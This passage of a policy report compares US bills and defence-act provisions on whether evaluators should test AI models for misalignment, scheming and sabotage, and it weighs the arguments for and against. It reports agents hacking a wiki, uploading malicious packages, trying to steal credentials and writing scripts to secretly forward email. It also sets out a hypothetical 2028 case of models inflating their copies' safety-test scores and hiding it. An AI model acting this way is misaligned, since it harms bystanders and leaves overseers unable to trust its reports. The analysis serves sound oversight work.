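However, the definition of loss of control also covers trivial events. It includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a chatbot that ignores a word limit has technically produced a loss-of-control scenario. AISI found some cheating in every model it checked, so the Energy Department would have to decide which deviations matter. Otherwise, it would report that an adverse incident was almost certain for every model.

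S. 2938 introduces its list of adverse incidents with "means", so only incidents on the list count. The other entries cover weaponization by America's adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Attempts also count. The list leaves a gap for ordinary misuse. If a chemist with no political motive used a model to poison a relative, the department might struggle to fit the case into any entry.

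The Energy Secretary could not add a risk to this list. The definition of a covered system applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law, which requires the same steps as an ordinary bill. If a company built a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress might take months or years to bring it into the programme.

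This restriction is easier to defend in S. 2938 than it would be in H.R. 9363. The definition in S. 2938 decides which companies face million-dollar fines, so legislators have a good reason to keep control of it. H.R. 9363 would create no such penalties and give the center no regulatory power, so a flexible definition would pose much less risk to companies.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would also make testing compulsory but covers different risks. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's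 recommendations before release. Gottheimer mentioned accountability for "rogue AI agents" separately, as one of several subjects for the next Congress.

A model that secretly damaged its developer's safety research would be a central case for the Hawley-Blumenthal programme, but the NSA might not look for such sabotage. The NSA could find that the model was good at hacking and recommend safeguards that happened to limit sabotage too.

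The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Adding a risk would therefore leave less time for the others. If each test run lasted 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, the agency would need to run about 65 at once to finish 3,000 in 30 days. It could do so with enough computers, but only if it had built the test before the model arrived.

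### Three broader bills

Other bills leave more to officials. S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), gives the Commerce Department's center 17 functions, from assessing AI systems to listing occupations that need training. One function is to examine safeguards against "unintended use" of AI to develop CBRN threats. Here the phrase refers to what people might do with a model, so it is closer to misuse than to misalignment.

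The same bill would create a joint programme of testbeds, or facilities for trying out AI systems, at the Energy and Commerce departments. The departments would have to prioritise several security subjects, including autonomous hacking, CBRN threats and critical infrastructure. Officials could add "such other capabilities" as they found necessary. That clause could cover a model's ability to evade oversight, though it fits a model's tendency to do so less well. The programme would end after seven years.

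H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), imposes the weakest duties. The center's activities "may include" evaluations, so a director could comply without testing any model. The bill does require the center to support research on safety risks, including "demonstrable safety risks" from people's use and misuse of AI. Newsom and Lutnick had also used the word "demonstrable". The bill's definition of red teaming is more helpful for work on misalignment because it includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

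The bill would also create a consortium of researchers, companies and civil society groups to identify gaps in the center's work. The consortium could publicly recommend tests for sabotage, but the director could ignore the recommendation. The center's legal basis would expire after six years.

The third is the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the center would write voluntary guidelines on subjects such as interpretability and model tampering, evaluate AI systems, and license the outside organisations that audit developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that the center would evaluate both American and foreign systems. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years.

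The summary does not list loss of control among the subjects the center would evaluate. But developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the center, and the draft defines those incidents to include loss of control. The center would therefore receive evidence about the risk even if it never tested for it, which could make the omission harder to justify over time.

| Bill | Risks listed for the evaluator | How officials could add another | Must developers allow tests? |
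|---|---|---|---|
| **H.R. 9363, after the committee's changes** | Cyber, CBRN, autonomous AI research | Open list and the director's discretion | No |
| **S. 2938** | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, damage to infrastructure and society | They could not; Congress would have to amend the law | Yes |
| **American AI Security Act** | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Perhaps through the Commerce Department's regulations | Yes |
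| **S. 3952 (testbeds)** | Autonomous hacking, CBRN, infrastructure, energy security | Officials may add other capabilities | No |
| **H.R. 8516** | None in particular | The director chooses | No |

### The defence and intelligence acts

Congress sets military policy each year in a defence authorization act, which often also contains provisions for the intelligence agencies. The act for 2026 became law in December 2025. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the parts most relevant to AI security.

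Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy against threats such as model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaks. All four also appear in almost the same words on H.R. 9363's security list, so the House bill's drafters may have borrowed them from the defence act. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. These provisions apply to AI that the military uses or might buy, and do not give the Pentagon a general power to test commercial models before release.

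Section 1535 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It sets up a committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The committee must consider how commanders will maintain oversight and whether people can override AI. This is a duty to write policy, so it does not require anyone to test whether a particular model would resist being overridden.

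The act also changes earlier intelligence authorization acts. According to Apollo's summary, Section 6601 has the NSA identify weaknesses in advanced AI, with a focus on theft or sabotage by hostile states. That means sabotage by people rather than by AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a separate bill, similarly concerns theft of AI technology by "threat actors". Section 6603 is more open to interpretation, because it requires standards for testing the trustworthiness of AI models used by the intelligence agencies. A model that deceives its operators is clearly untrustworthy, so officials could include tests for scheming.

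In its guide, Apollo argues that several of these sections could support work on "misalignment", which is Apollo's own word. It points out that a hostile insider could cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data, which would connect the older kind of sabotage to the newer one. The argument is reasonable, but Apollo develops tests for scheming, so it has an interest in reading the sections broadly.

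Two members of Congress proposed more direct language for the 2027 act. Foushee's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the Pentagon to review the risks of its advanced AI, including loss of control, which she describes as systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight, and cannot be reliably contained or terminated". Her definition of catastrophic risk also includes loss of human control that normal technical methods cannot reverse.

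Foushee's amendment would require the Secretary of Defense to reconsider decisions about individual systems at least every two years, certify annually that the amendment's bans still match the current risk, and recommend changes to Congress. These reviews would make it harder for officials to overlook an outdated list. The amendment's definition of an advanced system starts at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in S. 2938, and the Secretary could include other systems through benchmarks set by regulation.

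But one of her bans is probably too broad. It would stop the Pentagon from spending money on an advanced system that "demonstrates the capability" to resist shutdown, evade oversight or materially deceive the people in charge without their permission. Many frontier models can deceive people when a tester sets up the right conditions, so on a strict reading, the military might have to give up models that almost never deceive anyone in ordinary use. A rule based on both capability and propensity would better separate those models from ones that are prone to deceive.

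Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists "misalignment" as one of several "indicator properties of ambition", along with recursive self-improvement, hacking and deception. It adds self-preservation and shutdown avoidance as further properties to look for. Evaluators already have tests for hacking and some kinds of deception, but they would need much more guidance to measure ambition.

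Filing an amendment with the Rules Committee does not guarantee a debate or a vote in the House, so both texts are best read as proposals. The table lists the uses of the two disputed words and the nearest equivalents.

| Text | Relevant wording | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2026 defence act, Section 6601** | Sabotage by hostile states, in Apollo Research's summary | December 2025 | Law |
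| **Foushee amendment to H.R. 9363** | "Model misalignment" and "Model sabotage" | June 2026 | Withdrawn |
| **Sherman amendment to the 2027 defence bill** | "Misalignment", "shutdown avoidance" | June 2026 | Proposed |
| **Foushee amendment to the 2027 defence bill** | "Loss of control" | June 2026 | Proposed |
| **S. 2938** | "Loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior" | September 2025 | Introduced |

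The provisions for evaluators in H.R. 9363, S. 3952 and H.R. 8516 do not contain the words "misalignment" or "sabotage". Of the texts in the table, only the 2026 defence act is law, and the sabotage it refers to is by a foreign state.

### An invented discovery in 2028

Suppose Congress passes one of these bills early in 2027. In March 2028, researchers discover that several frontier models raise the scores of their own copies when asked to grade safety tests. The models hide this from their developers, and nobody has been hurt.

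Under H.R. 9363, the director could start work on a test the same week by treating the behaviour as a flaw or a national security risk. The center would still need each developer's permission to run the test on an unreleased model. A cautious director could instead decide that grading errors are unrelated to national security and do nothing. Congress might then hear about the problem in the department's annual report, if officials considered it a new capability.

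Under S. 2938, the behaviour would already count as scheming, so the Energy Department would have to include it in its tests. A developer could refuse to take part only if its model had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have no obvious reason to look for the behaviour. Someone would have to persuade Congress to add it, or perhaps the Commerce Department to cover it in regulations.

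Congress can take a long time to change a law like this. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supported, was an earlier attempt to establish the center in law. Its official purpose included evaluating the "safety" of AI systems, a word missing from the equivalent statement in H.R. 9363. The committee approved H.R. 9497 in September 2024, but it never became law, and 21 months later the committee voted on H.R. 9363 instead. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

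## Should misalignment and sabotage be in official assessments?

The committee's records don't explain why Representative Foushee withdrew her amendment on misalignment and sabotage, so this section takes the arguments over those words mainly from researchers, campaigners, companies and advisers to the president. A few of them changed their minds after the incidents of summer 2026.

People who want misalignment and sabotage on official lists generally argue that the harm could be very large, that developers have reason to understate it, that independent tests can reveal it, and that government can act on the results.

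### How large could the harm be?

*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, takes a similar view. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own opinion, praises the two senators' bill, S. 2938, for directing evaluators towards dangers such as loss of control and scheming. The author counts these among the failures "most likely to produce civilizational catastrophe".

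80,000 Hours admits that this year's incidents did no significant damage, so the predicted catastrophe is an extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody has defined how to measure progress towards a takeover, but few outsiders know the transcripts as well as she does.

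An official can accept the claim about harm without believing in a takeover. Most lists already include cyberattacks, because a criminal with a capable model might shut down a hospital network. An agent with the same skills could do the same damage while trying to raise its score on a test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that incidents like these could "easily occur in financial markets", as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The claim is fairly well supported for harm on the scale of a serious cyberattack and much less so for human extinction.

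### Do developers understate it?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump who still co-chairs the president's science council, thinks at least one developer does the opposite. In May 2025 he said that worries about losing control of AI were legitimate but that people were hyping them to a level there was "simply no evidence for". He later accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would suit it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires him, collects these remarks.

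A company can exaggerate the dangers of future models while understating what its current agents have done. General warnings carry little risk for the company and may make its products look powerful, while a report on what its agents did last month can lead to lawsuits and hearings. The Nation reports that after Reuters broke the story, OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked a German wiki. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI seems to have known about the hack for months. Researchers also found that agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and had tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions "benign".

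In September, however, OpenAI announced a system for disclosing such incidents and described six more, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In November it revealed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise. But OpenAI still decides what goes into its reports. Sacks's accusation that a developer is exaggerating is also a reason to test, because an independent test would be a good way to catch exaggeration.

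### What an outside test can find

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the American center, which would test models for "adversarial behavior or goals (such as deception or power-seeking)". The memo argues that even people who doubt particular dangers often support better evaluations. Apollo Research wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to add tests for scheming to the trials they already run on new systems, and to set acceptable failure rates beforehand. Setting the rates early would stop officials from changing them after seeing the results.

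Such tests can show that the behaviour exists, as AISI's did in July. They are much worse at ruling it out. The behaviour may be rare, and models often recognise when they are being tested, so officials who assume a model is safe because a test found nothing will sometimes be wrong.

Timing is another problem. MIRI regrets that S. 2938 would make companies disclose information before deploying a model, but not before training it or using it internally. A model that sabotaged its developer's safety research would do so before deployment.

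The tests would also cost a lot more than the center has. The Federation of American Scientists' memo estimates $155 million to $275 million to set up the larger center and $67 million to $155 million a year to run it, compared with the current $10 million. Some evaluations need a model's weights, which hostile states would try to steal, so the center would need its own highly secure computers. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than the 16,000 used to train one of Meta's Llama models.

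### Can government act on the result?

In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. The episode shows that the government can act, but the center's own evaluations seem to have had little to do with the decision, so it is poor evidence that a finding of sabotage would lead to action.

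A finding can also help without a government order if the developer fixes the problem. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their summer models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American center found. AISI has no power over either company, but it is better connected within its own government than the American center is.

Several proposals would tie tests to decisions about releasing models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan that OpenAI published in June. Under that plan, companies would have to assess their models for misalignment and loss of control, among other risks, and the center would evaluate models before release. But the center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A week later, Anthropic proposed that government should be able to block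 or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests. According to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker quotes, senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considers unsafe, with an appeal to the federal courts.

MIRI's author answers that early test results would inform a law even if they did not stop any model, because S. 2938 would give the Energy Department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This is a reasonable defence of testing before anyone has decided what to do with the results, provided that Congress considers the recommendation.

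### Is the risk too speculative?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection most carefully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They consider a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true level is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether it will happen.

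Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of other AI. They also expect people to stay in control of important decisions.

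The asteroid example is a poor argument for keeping misalignment off a list of risks to test, because astronomers responded to the speculative risk from YR4 by measuring the asteroid again. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend more research and monitoring, and they describe tests for deception as already standard for powerful models. Their argument is much stronger against a law that restricts AI on the assumption that misalignment will be catastrophic than against testing for it.

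They also changed part of their position after the summer. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. These concessions matter for sabotage because the robot in their example gets its first real test in a shop, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer could reject them.

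They still think extra money will do more good spent on control than on alignment. An evaluator who agreed would probably spend more time checking whether a developer's monitoring works than whether its model is aligned.

Sacks has changed less. In September he told CBS News that the reaction to AI was "becoming a panic", which he blamed partly on the election season, although he thought caution was warranted (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Congress has shown a greater change in interest. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts from a magazine interview that Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that about six came to a meeting he had arranged with one representative. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do.

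### Are the categories too vague to measure?

Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. OpenAI's plan would have the center develop one later, together with the companies it evaluates. Until then, she argues, a duty to monitor the risk cannot bind anyone. Congress had a similar problem with the law on reporting cyber incidents that it passed in 2022. Four years later, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

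But Khan adds that even cyber and CBRN capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and governments test for those anyway. Vagueness is a reason to write better definitions for the whole list, and some already exist. In September, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is close to the EU Code's wording. An evaluator can count how often an agent disables a monitor or falsifies a log without first agreeing on why it did so.

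Words that attribute motives to AI do cause problems. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises a popular account of the Hugging Face breach that described the agents' "conspiracy" and their sacrifices for one another. She thinks this language distracts from the people at OpenAI, who had spotted warning signs months earlier but failed to act on them. Moody makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue". Their criticism is a reason not to name an official category "scheming" and, to a lesser extent, "sabotage", which many readers take to imply a wish to do harm. Evaluators can still test for the conduct, and if anything the criticism suggests that they should examine the developer's safeguards in the same exercise.

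Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, uses the Morris worm to show how little motives can matter. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread too effectively, infecting about 6,000 machines within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. People set up an emergency response team without first having to decide whether the worm wanted anything.

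### Should a security agency keep to human adversaries?

The Commerce Department's 2025 instructions came close to this position. The search for covert misbehaviour applied to adversaries' AI systems, and the task list in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* has no matching entry for American ones. Officials have not defended the difference at length, but there is a good defence. Only a government has spies, secret intelligence and the power to retaliate, and these work against people. A company that builds a faulty product knows it better than any official does, and should pay to fix it. An agency that assigns its few experts to American companies' faults will have fewer left to study Chinese models.

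One reply builds on Apollo Research's point that an enemy can cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data. A tester who finds a misaligned model may not know whether an enemy or an accident caused the problem, so an agency that wanted to find only poisoned models would have to run much the same tests as one looking for both. Apollo also argues that American defence policy already requires AI to be reliable and governable, meaning that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. This argument is persuasive for models that the armed forces use, but it gives the Commerce Department less reason to test a chatbot for behaviour that no enemy planted.

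An Associated Press report on the American center has a better comparison for ordinary products. The federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, and nobody thinks it should do so only after an enemy has tampered with the brakes. But that agency's job is safety, so the comparison may support giving the work to a different body.

The objection would also weaken if agents stopped having owners. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works at OpenAI, expects "sovereign agents" whose weights are not in any single place where a person could switch them off, according to PJ Media's *Sam Altman's Most Serious Warning About AI Yet. Is It Hype?* (2026). Nobody has shown such an agent at work, but if he is right, an agency that looked only at human adversaries would have nobody to investigate in such cases.

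### Do cyber tests already cover the behaviour?

This objection has considerable merit. OpenAI says the misaligned behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach appeared during cybersecurity evaluations, and so did AISI's and Anthropic's cases. Narayanan and Kapoor call the incidents "primarily a security story". They would rather list specific harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each one. Those defences would work whether a criminal or a misaligned agent was responsible, so a separate category for misalignment might add little besides extra reporting.

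However, the testers in those cases were not looking for misalignment. A cyber evaluation measures whether the agent reached its target, and an agent that cheats or attacks a bystander on the way may get the same score as one that doesn't. People learned of the misbehavior from security alerts, victims and later searches through transcripts. If misalignment were on the list, someone would have to check the transcripts for it in every evaluation.

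Cyber tests also miss misconduct that needs no hacking. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the agent with the email scripts behaved that way because of training meant to make models resist prompt injection. Testing how well that agent could break into networks probably would not have uncovered the problem. Defences against hackers also would not stop a model from deliberately giving researchers bad advice.

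### Present harms such as discrimination

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society describes how concerns about bias lost ground in the American institute from the beginning. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for civil society's concerns to be part of every group's work. NIST did not do this, and the society group became one on safety and security. She sees the later turn to national security as part of the same history, in which official language moved over a decade from "ethical" AI to "safe" and then "secure" AI.

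Khan has a related criticism of OpenAI's plan, which defines safety as protection against catastrophe and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She finds the choice defensible but convenient, because the omitted harms are the ones that create continuing costs for a company that sells products. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that if AI develops like other technologies, entrenched bias, inequality and the erosion of trust matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

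Supporters of a longer list can point out that governments have not simply swapped one kind of risk for the other. Lutnick's 2025 list omitted both discrimination and misalignment, and Britain dropped bias in favour of crime and security but kept control, which was already on its list. This doesn't fully answer Oduro, because staff time is limited and people hired to study sabotage are not available to study bias. The better answer is that other regulators can deal with bias if they have the money and expertise, but most of them never see what agents do inside an AI company.

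### Queues and large firms

Sacks calls compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait in line for approval while China catches up. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, he also predicted that a federal AI department would refuse to release models until companies dealt with "disinformation" and unwelcome opinions.

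The length of the queue would depend mostly on the evaluator's budget. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the United States. If each released six models a year and every review took 30 days, the reviews would take 900 days in total. A center with one team would fall further behind every month, while one with three teams could keep up if the releases were evenly spread. Adding sabotage tests would not cause delays if they ran alongside the others. A deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan prevents long waits, but an underfunded evaluator that has to meet it does not really check anything.

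Sacks's worry about censorship is a reason to draft the list narrowly. A reviewer who is allowed to object to any "national security risk" can interfere with opinions more easily than one who must show that a model disabled its monitoring.

Many people besides Sacks argue that rules help large firms. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting who may build powerful models would leave more businesses dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect all of them. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests and exempting small developers, though a small developer's model may be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz answers the accusation of a marketing campaign by noting that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction. That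 is some evidence against a coordinated campaign, but a company that wanted to control its message would probably do the same.

### Three ways to include the risk in part

Assessors need to know how often a model deceives its user to tell a dangerous model from a merely capable one. Some people would test only what models can do, which avoids the arguments about minds and suits officials who already measure hacking skill. But assessors can measure how often a model deceives its user without determining its motives. The reasons for the behaviour become important later, when the developer tries to correct it. If training against prompt injection did cause the email scripts, for example, OpenAI would need to change that training.

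Another compromise is to list the risk for research but not for decisions about release, as OpenAI did with several risks in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding "an area in which compromise is healthy", although they want more of it to go to questions such as how criminals actually use AI. A research listing lets evaluators improve an unreliable test without delaying a product's release. But the risk could stay in the research category permanently if nobody says what result would move it out. Officials would also need a plan for what to do if a research test finds something alarming in a model due for release the following week.

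Governments can also treat misaligned behaviour as a type of incident, as October's federal guidance does. Companies then report what has already happened, which requires no prediction and gives evaluators real cases from which to design tests. This works only if developers notice incidents and admit to them, and successful sabotage goes unnoticed. The reports also have to reach people who can use them. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would give enforcement to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and leave out the testing center, though he had not yet studied the bill closely.

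### Facts, burden of proof and the work of government

Some of these disagreements are about facts, so evidence could change people's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. They see the summer's events as support, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public reacted fiercely. Cotra, looking at the same breach, expects later groups of agents to cover their tracks better, so there may not be another warning as clear. Evaluators could help settle this by measuring how well each new generation of models conceals unauthorised acts. They could also give the same models both cyber tests and sabotage tests, and see whether the cyber results predict the sabotage results.

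Better measurements would do less to settle who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which often differ by orders of magnitude because there are no similar past events to draw on. MIRI's author believes that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so he would make developers disclose what they are doing before anyone has proved them dangerous. How far these principles conflict depends on what the state asks for. A voluntary test restricts no one, while a law that makes a company hand over its code and weights restricts it somewhat, and a power to block releases needs the most justification.

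A third group of disagreements is about what governments should be responsible for. Sacks told CBS News that it is "on them" (the companies) to make their products safe, and that those who can't should step aside for people who can. Someone could accept all the evidence about misalignment and still agree with him, or prefer to leave the matter to the courts. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would give a developer a strong reason to prevent another break-in. But liability does little about undetected sabotage, since no one would know there was a reason to sue.

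Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs.
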